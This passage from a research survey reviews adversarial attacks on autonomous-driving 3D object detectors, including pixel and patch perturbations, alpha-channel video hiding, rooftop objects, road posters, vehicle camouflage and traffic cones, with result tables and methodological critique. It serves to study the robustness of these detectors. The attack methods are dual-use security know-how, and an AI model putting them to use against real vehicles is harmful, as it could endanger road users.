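L_loc = (1/N) · Σ ( |position error| + |orientation error| + |velocity error| )

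Both losses cover only labelled objects, so neither directly rewards the attacker for inventing new ones.

For pixel attacks, Xie and colleagues used PGD with a budget of ε = 5, a step size of 0.1 and between 1 and 50 steps. The paper doesn't state the scale, but this budget is about 2% of the usual 0 to 255 range. A pixel needs at least 50 steps to move by 5, so a ten-step attack can move it by at most 1 from its starting value. Scores averaged over different numbers of steps therefore mix weak attacks with strong ones.

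The patch attacks placed a patch at the centre of each object and scaled it to between 0.1 and 0.4 of the object's size in the image, so a bus got a larger patch than a pedestrian at the same distance. Patches generally did less damage than pixel changes, which can affect the whole image.

The table shows results for five detectors that use input from a single time step. The attacked scores are percentages averaged over the pixel and patch attacks. They come from nuScenes-mini, a small subset, while the clean scores come from the full validation set, so the drops are approximate.

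| Detector | Clean NDS | NDS under attack | Clean mAP | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 39.5 | 13.4 | 32.1 | 7.1 |
| BEVDet-R50 | 37.7 | 10.7 | 29.9 | 6.3 |
| BEVDepth-R50 | 40.6 | 14.9 | 33.3 | 9.2 |
| PETR-R50 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 31.7 | 6.4 |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 17.6 | 34.7 | 10.8 |

The detectors did worse than these averages when Xie and colleagues also ran AutoPGD, which adds momentum, adjusts its step size and restarts from the most damaging input found so far. Ten steps reduced PETR to 0.94% mAP, although its NDS was still 8.8% because that score also counts the quality of matched boxes. DETR3D fell to 5.2% mAP and BEVDet to 2.0%. Part of AutoPGD's advantage may come from its larger steps, as its first step was ten times as large as the study's PGD steps.

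### Does a bird's-eye view help?

According to Xie and colleagues, BEV detectors resist localisation attacks better than monocular ones but have no clear advantage against classification attacks. They compared four detectors with similar clean scores and the same ResNet101 backbone. Under the pixel attack on localisation, BEVDepth kept an NDS of 16.9% and BEVDet 14.1%, while both monocular detectors fell to about 11%. Under the pixel attack on classification, the monocular detectors scored higher, with 17.0% for PGD-Det and 15.4% for FCOS3D, compared with 14.4% for BEVDepth and 11.2% for BEVDet.

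The BEV detectors' advantage in localisation is less consistent with patches, where PGD-Det scored slightly higher than BEVDet. Unlike the monocular detectors, the two BEV detectors were also trained with a sampling method that shows rare classes more often. The same method raised DETR3D's average NDS under attack by 11%. That is too little to explain BEVDepth's 53% lead over PGD-Det under the pixel localisation attack, but it could account for smaller differences.

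In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird’s-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) concluded that BEV detectors are more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They attacked five camera detectors and two fusion detectors on nuScenes, using ten steps of PGD to maximise the whole training loss. They also optimised a separate patch for each object in each frame. The table gives mAP and NDS in per cent, and the patches in the last column are 5% of the size of the object's box.

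| Detector | Clean | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 8 | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 29.8 / 37.7 | 9.3 / 19.1 | 1.2 / 6.4 | 8.4 / 16.2 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 / 37.2 | 3.3 / 6.8 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 3.0 / 7.9 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 / 40.4 | 3.7 / 7.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 4.3 / 9.1 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 / 42.2 | 1.8 / 15.9 | 0.3 / 5.1 | 6.0 / 16.8 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 / 47.9 | 1.6 / 11.7 | 0.2 / 3.6 | 4.9 / 15.9 |
| TransFusion (fusion) | 67.2 / 70.9 | 48.7 / 61.4 | 28.3 / 51.3 | 55.6 / 64.7 |
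| BEVFusion (fusion) | 68.5 / 71.4 | 30.7 / 50.1 | 7.5 / 36.1 | 39.1 / 55.0 |

BEVFormer had the highest clean mAP of the five camera detectors but the lowest under PGD at ε = 1. (The paper's running text gives 6.3% for this result, but that figure is for FGSM, a single-step gradient attack.) At ε = 0.1, BEVFormer lost more than half its mAP. Image files normally store whole-number pixel values, so rounding would erase such a small change. An attacker would have to alter the values after the software had loaded the image, so the results at ε = 1 and above are more relevant to attacks on stored images.

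The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found FCOS3D more robust than BEVDet and BEVDepth under pixel attacks that included classification. Under patch attacks, however, FCOS3D scored well above BEVDepth in Zhu and colleagues' test but slightly below it in Xie and colleagues' attack on classification. Zhu and colleagues did not separately attack localisation, where Xie and colleagues found BEV detectors stronger. Xie and colleagues also count DETR3D as a BEV detector, while Zhu and colleagues use it as the non-BEV counterpart to BEVFormer. *SABER* (2025) summarises early camera studies as finding that BEV representations generally improve robustness to pixel and patch attacks, which is too broad a claim given these results.

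Image resolution accounts for part of the difference. BEVDet and BEVDepth took images of 704 by 256 pixels, far smaller than the 1600 by 900 that Xie and colleagues list for FCOS3D. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet at 1408 by 512, its NDS at ε = 1 rose from 6.8% to 10.8%, still well below FCOS3D's 19.1%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the BEV map. They measured how much PGD changed the image features of DETR3D and BEVFormer, which share a backbone, and found almost the same change in both, so the difference in robustness should arise after the backbone. In BEVFormer's map, the attack produced strong activations in empty areas, which led to many false positives. A map of the whole surroundings contains many such areas for an attacker to exploit. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a visual inspection of one detector, and BEVFormer also differs from DETR3D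 in using earlier frames.

The same models ranked differently under random noise. With Gaussian noise on the images, BEVFormer scored 16.5% mAP and FCOS3D 2.7%. PGD at ε = 1 left BEVFormer with 1.6% and FCOS3D with 9.3%, so choosing between them on the noise test alone would favor the model that is more vulnerable to PGD.

### Depth estimates

Xie and colleagues also conclude that accurate depth estimation makes detectors more robust. Their best evidence compares BEVDet with BEVDepth, which uses LiDAR measurements to supervise its depth estimates during training. BEVDepth's average NDS under attack was 40% higher than BEVDet's with a ResNet50 backbone and 21% higher with the larger ResNet101. Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference at ε = 1, where BEVDepth scored 7.0% and BEVDet 6.8%, although BEVDepth did somewhat better against patches. Accurate depth seems to help against weaker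 attacks, but there is little sign that it helps against strong PGD.

The evidence that detectors without a depth estimate are more robust is weaker. Xie and colleagues say only that such detectors have the potential to be more robust, and their claim relies heavily on results for DETR3D. PETR, which also lacks a depth estimate, scored lower under attack than BEVDepth. Under AutoPGD, DETR3D's NDS was 13.7%, below FCOS3D's 15.6% and PGD-Det's 17.0%.

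Which detector appears more robust can also depend on the metric. In Zhu and colleagues' test at ε = 1, DETR3D had more than twice BEVDepth's NDS but only half its mAP. DETR3D found fewer objects correctly, and its NDS was higher because its estimates were better for the boxes that still matched. The higher NDS is therefore a poor reason to call DETR3D more robust if the main concern is missed cars.

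Later work has not answered these questions for newer models. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) ran FGSM, PGD and another gradient attack on nuScenes, but again targeted FCOS3D and PGD-Det.

### Earlier frames

Some detectors combine the current images with features from earlier ones. Xie and colleagues found that this makes detectors more robust when the earlier frames are clean. They attacked only the current frame of BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D, which add one recent frame to BEVDepth and BEVDet. BEVDepth4D had an average NDS of 21.4% under attack, compared with 14.9% for BEVDepth. BEVDet4D had an average of 15.9%, compared with 10.7% for BEVDet.

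An attacker who can alter one frame can often alter the next. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked every frame when testing BEVFormer, which carries features forward from frame to frame. The larger model, BEVFormer-Base, scored 14.5% NDS with this history and 15.9% without it, which they attribute to errors that build up over time. Under the same conditions, history still helped the smaller model, BEVFormer-Small, which scored 15.9% with it and 13.2% without it.

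Their measurements of BEVFormer's internal features also suggest that the error builds up only to a limited extent across frames. Under a continuous attack, the error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. When they attacked only the eleventh frame, the error there was 0.16.

Zhu and colleagues tested patches that stay on an object for a whole sequence. They fixed each patch to a position in 3D space and projected it into every camera image, so that it looked consistent across views and over time. Under this attack, BEVFormer scored 35.0% NDS when it used earlier frames and 30.3% when it didn't. BEVDet4D, which also uses earlier frames, scored 17.5%, compared with 12.7% for the single-frame BEVDet. This attack is harder than computing a new perturbation for each frame, because one patch has to work in many frames.

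Detectors that use history also have higher clean scores, partly because several frames make it easier to estimate velocity, which counts towards NDS. In Xie and colleagues' tests, history raised BEVFormer-Base's clean NDS from 41.3% to 51.8%. A higher NDS under attack therefore does not necessarily mean that a detector lost a smaller share of its accuracy. The study also did not report NDS for the same detector under both conditions. It would be fairer to attack BEVDet4D once in the current frame only and once in both frames, with the same budget.

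### One patch for many objects

A patch that works on only one object in one frame is of limited use to an attacker, so Xie and colleagues trained universal patches of 100 by 100 pixels. Each patch was meant to make a detector classify cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars. They resized each patch to fit each object and tested it on unseen scenes and other detectors. They used random patches of the same size as a control, because any patch hides part of the object.

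In black-box tests, a patch trained on FCOS3D reduced PETR's mAP from 25.2% with a random patch to 6.8%, a relative drop of 73%. It reduced DETR3D's mAP by 25% and BEVFormer's by 22%.

Patches trained on BEVDet and BEVDepth transferred poorly and also did little damage to the detectors they were trained on. BEVDepth lost only 7% of its mAP to its own patch, compared with 53% to one trained on PGD-Det. Training on BEVDepth evidently failed to find an effective patch, even though one existed. Similarly, perturbations made on another model often damaged voxel-based LiDAR detectors on KITTI more than white-box ones, which use the detector's own gradients. In both cases, a weak white-box attack is poor evidence that a detector is robust.

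### Camera detectors on KITTI

Xie and colleagues also tested a universal patch, which they had trained on nuScenes with PGD-Det, on the KITTI version of the task. On moderate objects, the detector's score fell from 54.5 without a patch to 44.4 with a random patch and 37.2 with the trained one, so covering part of the object caused more than half of the loss. The drops were similar on the easy and hard sets. The paper doesn't name the metric, so the absolute scores are hard to compare with other KITTI results. However, the gap between the random and trained patches shows that the trained pattern still had an effect on a different dataset.

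Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used KITTI videos to attack five 2D detectors: three versions of YOLO, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Their attack needs no gradients or queries. It exploits the alpha channel, a fourth value that some video formats store for each pixel alongside red, green and blue. Alpha gives the pixel's opacity on a scale from 0 to 1. A video player with a black background displays:

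displayed value = alpha × stored colour

Most detectors discard the alpha (transparency) channel and process only the stored colour. An attacker can therefore store a hidden video in the colour channels and set alpha to the visible video's brightness divided by the hidden video's brightness. If a hidden pixel has brightness 0.8 and the visible one should have 0.2, alpha is 0.25, so a person sees 0.2 while the detector receives 0.8. The method works only in greyscale, and because alpha cannot exceed 1, Yi and colleagues kept the visible video's brightness at or below 0.4 and the hidden video's at or above it.

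One study combined ten KITTI tracking videos with ten others, so that each combination had a visible video and a hidden one, and compared the detectors' boxes with the labels of each original video. Similarity was measured by taking each predicted box's highest IoU with any labelled box in the corresponding frame, then averaging over the boxes in each frame and over all frames. The average similarity was 44.1% with the hidden videos and 8.2% with the visible ones. The paper reports a 100% success rate because the hidden video was the best match among all 21 candidates in every test.

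These figures don't measure a drop in accuracy. The similarity score ignores labelled objects that the detector misses, so a frame with ten cars scores 100% if the detector finds only one and gives it a perfect box. The calculation also includes no score for the same detector on unaltered video, so a similarity of 44.1% doesn't mean that the attack removed 55.9% of the detector's accuracy.

The detectors work normally on the images they receive. The fault is in the software that prepares the video, and the simple remedy Yi and colleagues propose is to combine each frame with a black background before detection, as a video player does. The attacker also has to get a specially prepared file into the system, so the experiment is more relevant to video uploads than to a car's live camera feed.

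### Fusion detectors attacked through the camera

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked the fusion detector AVOD on KITTI. They changed only the images and had white-box access. To hide objects, they minimised:

Σ confidence(b) + λ · ‖δ‖₂

The sum runs over the candidate boxes b around an object, δ is the change to the image and λ sets how strongly the attack favours small changes. A detector normally outputs only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so the team lowered the confidence of the visible box until it disappeared, then did the same with any box that replaced it.

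The sample of 3,000 frames contained 10,920 vehicles and 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists that AVOD had detected before the attack. The attack hid 94.17% of the vehicles and 97.11% of the pedestrians and cyclists. Attempts to create false objects succeeded 89.1% of the time for vehicles and 91.33% for pedestrians and cyclists, even though the attack allowed them only where the LiDAR had returned some points. Creating a false object took more than four times as much distortion as hiding a real one. The attack penalised large changes but set no fixed limit on them, so these rates are not comparable with results at a given ε.

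A single patch used on all vehicles hid 64.03% of them, while random patches hid none. The 64.03% was measured on the same validation set used to optimise the patch, and no result is reported for separate images, so it is unclear how well the patch would work on new cars.

Park and colleagues then tested which sensor AVOD relied on by pairing the image from one frame with the LiDAR scan from another. Across 360,000 combinations, 91% of the boxes were correct for the scene in the LiDAR scan. AVOD thus depended mainly on LiDAR and could tolerate an ordinary image of the wrong scene, yet an image optimised to attack it could still hide almost any car.

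### How image errors reach the fused output

Many fusion detectors join camera features F_C and LiDAR features F_L and pass both through a shared layer. In simplified form, this layer computes:

h = W_C · F_C + W_L · F_L

W_C and W_L are learned weights. If an attack changes the camera features by Δ, the result h changes by W_C · Δ, regardless of the LiDAR features. The correct LiDAR data are still present, but they don't cancel the error. Later layers could correct it only if they had learned to recognise conflicts between the sensors, and ordinary training data contain few such conflicts.

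BEVFusion combines camera and LiDAR features on a shared map and proposes objects from the result. TransFusion makes its early proposals from LiDAR features alone and adds image features afterwards. Zhu and colleagues believe this is why TransFusion resisted image attacks better, with 28.3% mAP at ε = 8 compared with BEVFusion's 7.5%. BEVFusion did better when they perturbed only the LiDAR points, which is consistent with TransFusion relying more on LiDAR.

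LiDAR limits the damage. At ε = 8, none of the camera-only detectors kept more than 1.2% mAP. But under this attack, both fusion detectors would have scored higher using a good LiDAR detector's output and no camera. CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR alone, scored 58.0% on clean nuScenes data in Chandorkar and colleagues' benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also blanked out three of the six cameras, which affected the fusion detectors only slightly, and much less than the perturbed images did.

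In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Cheng, Choi and colleagues asked which parts of an image an attacker needs to control. They optimised a perturbation together with a mask that sets its strength in each area. They penalised large masks, so the mask stayed strong only where changes reduced the detector's confidence most. These areas were mainly on the objects in four of six fusion detectors, but covered the whole scene, including the road, in two versions of BEVFusion, from MIT and Peking University (PKU).

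The team then tested patches on the road and on single objects in 375 selected nuScenes frames. The table gives mAP in per cent for road patches and the target's average confidence for object patches. The mAP values cannot be compared with results on the full validation set.

| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
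| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6 | 55.3 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4 | 35.3 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch affected only the two BEVFusion models, but it affected them severely. In the PKU version, pedestrian AP fell from 99.0% to 24.2%. The patch covers none of these pedestrians, so the error must spread through the network's features. The patch also worked on objects that were absent during optimisation. However, each patch was optimised for one scene with a stationary car, so the result does not show that a single patch would work across different roads.

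A patch on the target object reduced every detector's confidence in that object, by 69% to 89% in the fusion models and by 90% in BEVFormer, while mAP for other objects hardly changed. The target's LiDAR returns were intact throughout, but they did little to limit the loss of confidence.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, TransFusion lost the most confidence of the six fusion models and BEVFusion-MIT the least, the reverse of their order in Zhu and colleagues' patch tests. The different metrics may explain this. Zhu and colleagues put patches on all objects and measured mAP, which can stay high if TransFusion's confidence falls by a similar proportion on every object. Cheng and colleagues measured the confidence of one target, which would reflect the full loss. Reporting both metrics for both kinds of attack would show whether TransFusion is more robust or only appears so under mAP.

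To test printed patches, Cheng and colleagues replaced the front images of 30 nuScenes frames with their own photographs of pedestrians in similar positions, but kept the original LiDAR data. A patch reduced the average detection confidence for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but it wasn't a full test with both sensors because the LiDAR scans came from different people on a different road.

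No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these camera-only attacks on newer camera-LiDAR detectors. The closest recent work, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested camera-radar detectors. It applied blur and lens distortion to the front camera images of nuScenes, without optimising the changes against the detectors. The strongest Gaussian blur reduced the mAP of one detector, CRN, from 47.3% to 35.3%, and that of another, RADIANT, from 36.3% to 27.2%.

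Five of the eight camera attacks left CRN at 35.3% or 35.4% mAP at their highest setting. This appears to be CRN's score when the front camera contributes almost nothing and the other five still work. An attack on all six cameras, or one that uses gradients to create false objects, could therefore lower the score further.

Attacks on the radar data had less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points reduced CRN's mAP from 57.5% to 55.9%, and adding 50% more false points reduced it to 53.7%. (The clean score differs from the one in the camera tests, so only changes within each set of tests are comparable.) Zhou and colleagues explain that these detectors rely mainly on dense camera features and filter out many radar points that don't match an object in the image. This filtering protects them against false radar points, but it also means the radar can do little to correct errors caused by a perturbed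 image.

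## Adversarial objects inserted into recorded scenes

An attacker on a real road can put a physical object where a car's sensors will record it, but cannot edit the camera's pixels or move individual LiDAR points. Since 2020, researchers have simulated attacks with such objects by rendering them into KITTI and nuScenes recordings. They optimise the object so that one design disturbs a detector across many scenes.

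### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a 3D model, often a mesh (a surface made of small triangles), and picks a place for it in a recorded scene. For a camera, the renderer uses the camera's calibration to work out which pixels the object would cover and in what colours. For LiDAR, it traces laser beams at the sensor's own angles, adds a point wherever a beam hits the object and deletes recorded points behind it. The attacker then runs the detector and uses the result to adjust the object's shape or texture:

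maximise, over o, the average of L(R(x, o, t)) across scenes x and placements t

Here o is the object, R renders it into scene x at placement t, and L measures the attack's success, for example by how much the detector's confidence in a particular car falls.

Because of the averaging, a design that works from only one angle or distance scores badly. Cameras with overlapping views record the same object, and every added LiDAR point lies on a real beam. A sensor with fixed beam angles can only record a point nearer or farther along a beam, but the point perturbations in the KITTI and nuScenes benchmarks can leave points off the beams.

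The simulation usually leaves out shadows, reflective materials and the difference between a colour on a screen and the same colour in print. The recorded car also drives on as it did on the day, even if the detector reports a false obstacle. An inserted object can cause errors even without being optimised, because it covers other objects or looks unlike anything in the training data. A good study therefore also tests an unoptimised version of the object.

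### Objects on car roofs

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), Tu, Ren and colleagues designed a rooftop object to hide any car from a LiDAR detector. They used KITTI, with 6,864 cars for training and 6,544 for validation, and excluded cars with fewer than ten LiDAR points. The optimisation started from a sphere and reshaped it within a box of 1.4 by 1.4 by 1 m. An attack succeeded if the detector found the car with a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.7 before the object was added but not after.

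Their main target was PIXOR, which converts the point cloud into a grid of occupied and empty voxels. Gradients can't pass through this step, so they used a genetic algorithm to compare detectors. On a variant of PIXOR that records point density and allows gradients, white-box and black-box attacks worked about equally well. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a row for each detector under attack and a column for each detector used to make the object.

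| Detector under attack | Made on PIXOR | Made on PIXOR (density) | Made on PointRCNN | Made on PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3 | 66.4 | 33.3 | 54.9 |
| PIXOR (density) | 66.0 | 80.9 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| PointRCNN | 20.1 | 20.0 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| PointPillars | 8.2 | 7.7 | 20.5 | 57.5 |

Tu and colleagues found PointRCNN the hardest detector to fool. Their success rate against it was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance. They suggest this is because PointRCNN proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car with many points produces too many proposals to suppress. In Zhang and colleagues' KITTI benchmark, however, moving points by up to 10 cm removed most of PointRCNN's accuracy.

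Giving PIXOR the pillar encoding used by PointPillars, while keeping the rest of the network, made it much more robust to the rooftop object. The same encoding seems to explain why PointPillars' performance collapsed when Zhang and colleagues slightly shifted points across the whole scan. A detector's resistance to such shifts is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to one bulky object.

The team simulated all the LiDAR returns and did not build the object. No later study seems to have repeated the rooftop attack on newer LiDAR detectors with KITTI or nuScenes.

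### Is the object adversarial or only unfamiliar?

Few cars in KITTI carry anything on the roof, so the detectors may fail because their training data rarely include such cars, rather than because the object's shape exploits a deeper weakness. Tu and colleagues describe their examples as far outside the training distribution, and two of their experiments help distinguish between the two explanations.

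One experiment put everyday objects on car roofs and let the optimisation move each vertex by up to 3 cm, rotate the object freely and shift it by up to 10 cm. A separate shape classifier still recognised the altered objects. Another experiment retrained PIXOR with data augmentation, placing a random mesh on one random car in every training frame, and then optimised new objects against the retrained detector. The table shows the percentage of cars hidden.

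| Object on the roof | Not optimised | Optimised | Optimised, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 |
| Bicycle | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 |

An ordinary couch hid almost a quarter of the cars from the detector, so an unfamiliar object can cause missed detections even without an attacker. But small optimised changes nearly tripled that figure, and the unoptimised sphere had little effect although it was as large as the adversarial object.

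Retraining with random, non-adversarial meshes reduced the success rate of the free-form object from 77.3% to 14.4% and slightly raised AP on ordinary KITTI data, from 74.37% to 74.92%. Training on adversarial meshes was only slightly more effective, reducing the success rate to 10.8%. Most of the weakness therefore came from a gap in the training data, so the objection is largely right about the cause.

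The attack can still do harm, because any detector in use has gaps in its training data and an attacker can search for them. Adding random objects on roofs to the training data fills only one of these gaps. The 14.4% figure also comes from one kind of search against one detector, and a better search might hide more cars.

### One object for camera and LiDAR

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) gave the rooftop object colours as well as a shape and attacked MMF, a detector that fuses LiDAR with a front camera. They used 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from Xenith, a set of daytime recordings from North American cities, and optimised one object for all the vehicles in each dataset.

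A vehicle again counted as hidden if the detector no longer produced a box with an IoU above 0.7. The team also counted false objects, defined as boxes that overlapped no earlier detection and had an IoU below 0.3 with every labelled object.

To find out which sensor was more vulnerable, Tu and colleagues optimised the object against either the image branch or the LiDAR branch alone, but still rendered it into both inputs. The attack on the image branch was much stronger than the one on the LiDAR branch, which was very weak. They conclude that adding a camera made the detector easier to fool than one using only LiDAR.

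The object also produced false detections far from the vehicle that carried it. MMF projects image features into 3D space, and inaccurate matching between pixels and LiDAR points can place the disturbed features far from their source. Errors from Cheng and colleagues' road patches later spread similarly in BEVFusion. Retraining MMF on adversarial objects reduced missed vehicles much more than distant false detections, so filling gaps in the training data may not be enough to protect a fusion detector.

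### A car that hides other cars

In a rooftop attack, the attacker needs access to the vehicle being hidden. Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, avoided this by using a separate car whose texture makes the detector miss the objects around it. They rendered the car with a neural radiance field, a network that gives the colour and density of every point in a volume and can therefore produce realistic images from any angle. They kept the car's shape normal and optimised only its texture to lower the confidence of every box in the scene.

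The texture was optimised on nuScenes' training scenes and tested on the validation scenes, with the car at random positions and angles. Six camera detectors lost between 43% (BEVFormer-Base) and 61% (DETR3D) of their mAP. Monocular and BEV models were about equally robust, consistent with the mixed results of the pixel attacks.

However, the inserted car causes part of this drop without any adversarial texture. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary version on BEVDet:

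| Inserted car | mAP (%) | NDS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary texture | 23.4 | 30.2 |
| Adversarial texture on the side only | 14.9 | 26.5 |
| Adversarial texture all over | 13.2 | 22.4 |

The ordinary car accounts for 7.3 of the 17.5 points of lost mAP and for half of the lost NDS. It covers real objects, and a correct detection of it counts as a false positive because the labels don't include it. The paper gives this control for BEVDet only, so the adversarial share of the other five drops is unknown. *SABER* shows the same problem in a nuScenes scene, where the car from *Adv3D* disturbed the detections near the recording vehicle even before it was optimised. The attack in *SABER* places a smaller object near other vehicles, and this object had little effect on the detections until it was optimised.

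The texture also transferred between detectors. DETR3D kept the highest mAP against textures made on other models, between 17.0% and 21.2%, and Li and colleagues judge it the most resistant to them. But it also had the highest clean mAP of the five detectors in that test, and it kept 55% of that on average, while BEVFormer-Tiny kept 64%. The team's adversarial training protected the detector against the texture used in training but not against a new one.

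### A poster that creates a car

The attacks so far mainly hide objects. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) instead used a poster on the road surface to make camera detectors report a vehicle that isn't there. Their method, AdvRoad, produces 2 by 4 m posters that resemble asphalt. They trained a generator network to imitate the roads in more than 2,000 drone photographs, and used the detector's loss to teach it to add features that the detector mistakes for a vehicle.

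The team trained the generator on the nuScenes training set. They tested it by placing posters at two positions in each of 1,000 validation frames, 7 to 10 m in front of or behind the car, for a total of 2,000 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object centred within 2 m of the poster's centre.

The table shows success rates in per cent for versions of three detectors with different image backbones. The controls are the empty road, a random pattern and a photograph of a real vehicle. AdvPoster is an earlier method in which the attacker optimises the pixels freely, so the resulting image stands out from the road.

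| Detector | Empty road | Random pattern | Vehicle photo | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 30.4 | 62.6 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet-SwinT | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 60.2 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D-R50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 86.9 |
| BEVDet4D-SwinT | 1.2 | 1.4 | 23.4 | 39.1 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer-R50 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 44.5 | 82.6 |
| BEVFormer-SwinT | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 83.9 |

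AdvRoad adapts its poster to each test frame before the attack, so its figures do not measure how well a poster works in a new scene. Without this step, the success rate on BEVDet-R50 was 23.4%, lower than that of the vehicle photograph. To adapt a poster this way, a real attacker would need an image of the road matching what the victim's camera will later record, including the light and traffic. AdvPoster uses one poster for all scenes and still has a success rate above 80%, so a poster can work in new scenes, but making it look like road reduces its effect considerably.

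The 2 m limit is also generous, since the edge of a 4 m poster is 2 m from its centre. With a 0.5 m limit, the adapted posters succeeded in 23.3% of attempts on BEVDet-R50. The team also ran the attack in KITTI scenes, where it worked best at 9 to 10 m.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on the posters for two epochs, AdvPoster's success rate fell below 2%, while AdvRoad's was still about 20%. The objection that these attacks work because the detectors' training data lacked such posters therefore applies strongly to a single fixed pattern, but less to a generator that can produce many patterns.

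For a physical test, the team printed a poster on banner fabric. They could not use a nuScenes detector because these models depend on the camera's properties, so they built a platform with its own camera and trained a new detector for it. The poster succeeded in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). Its success rate was 40.2% when wrinkled and 43.8% when partly covered.

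The physical test confirms that the method still works when the poster is printed and captured through a real lens. It does not test whether a poster made on nuScenes would fool a detector on another car, and the results include no control with an empty road or an ordinary picture. The team chose which poster to print, which may partly explain why the rate in sunlight is higher than the 23.4% for posters drawn at random in the digital test. The team did not test the attack in rain or darkness and expects it to work poorly in both.

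### Camouflage that seems to move a car

In a driving system, a tracker links detections from successive frames, a predictor extends each object's path, and a planner decides how to drive, so not every detection causes braking. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) targeted this whole chain by covering a vehicle with a fixed pattern whose appearance changes as the victim car drives past. Each new view shifts the detected box a little farther towards the victim's lane, so the patterned vehicle appears to be cutting in.

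The attacks targeted three BEV camera detectors, BEVDet, BEVDepth and FastBEV++, in 220 nuScenes scenarios. Each attack covered three consecutive frames. The detectors were connected to two different combinations of tracker, predictor and planner, and an attack counted as successful if the planner's output required a deceleration of at least 3.0 m/s² within those frames.

The two groups of scenarios provide different kinds of evidence. In 120 scenarios, an SUV or a sedan drove ahead of the victim on the right, in the same direction. For these, the team used cross-validation, optimising each pattern on four fifths of the scenarios in a category and testing it on the rest. On average, the patterns caused hard braking in 55.3% of tests with one planning system and 62.2% with the other, and no combination exceeded 66.7%.

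The other 100 scenarios covered ten rarer situations with 4 to 19 examples each. These were too few to split for cross-validation, so the team optimised and tested each pattern on the same scenarios. The average success rate was 75.6%, and the paper's headline figure of 87.5% comes from seven successes in eight scenarios with a van. Only the cross-validated results indicate how the camouflage would work in a new place. The difference in success rates between the two groups may reflect overfitting, the different vehicles and positions, or both.

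Ju and colleagues do not report how often the planners braked hard for the same vehicles without camouflage. The closest substitute for a control is a version of the attack on BEVDet that omits the term pushing the box sideways. In that version, the box moved only 0.12 m by the third frame, but the planners braked hard in 15.8% and 23.3% of cases, compared with 57.5% and 65.0% for the full attack. Some of the braking may therefore have other causes, although most seems to depend on the sideways shift.

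In the cross-validated tests, the average shift was 0.12 m in the first frame, 0.29 m in the second and 0.52 m in the third. Detections with errors of this size mostly still count as matches under the nuScenes rule, so mAP alone could fail to reveal the attack.

The attacker needs access to the target detector. When the team tested a pattern on a detector other than the one used to make it, the largest shift in the third frame was 0.13 m. All the results come from rendered images. Because the recorded car never brakes, the results don't show whether the planner would have corrected itself a moment later, when the car was slower and the view had changed.

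### A traffic cone recorded by both sensors over time

Many nuScenes detectors combine current data with earlier frames or LiDAR sweeps, so an object inserted only into the newest data would seem to appear suddenly. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) rendered a traffic cone into the earlier data as well, as seen from the car's position at each moment. They attacked the camera-based detector BEVFormer and the fusion detectors BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. They changed only one camera view, the front one.

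The team divided nuScenes' training scenes into one part for optimisation and another for choosing settings, and used all 150 official validation scenes for the test. They placed the cone 6.5 m ahead in three slightly different positions per scene, then kept only the 181 of 450 placements in which all three detectors found the ordinary cone. An attack succeeded if the highest confidence for a cone within 1 m of the true position fell below 0.3. The table gives the average confidence, with success rates in brackets.

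| Detector | Ordinary cone | Random colours | Optimised colours | Optimised colours and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.543 | 0.563 | 0.028 (100%) | 0.017 (100%) |
| BEVFusion | 0.443 | 0.450 | 0.368 (22.9%) | 0.180 (80.7%) |
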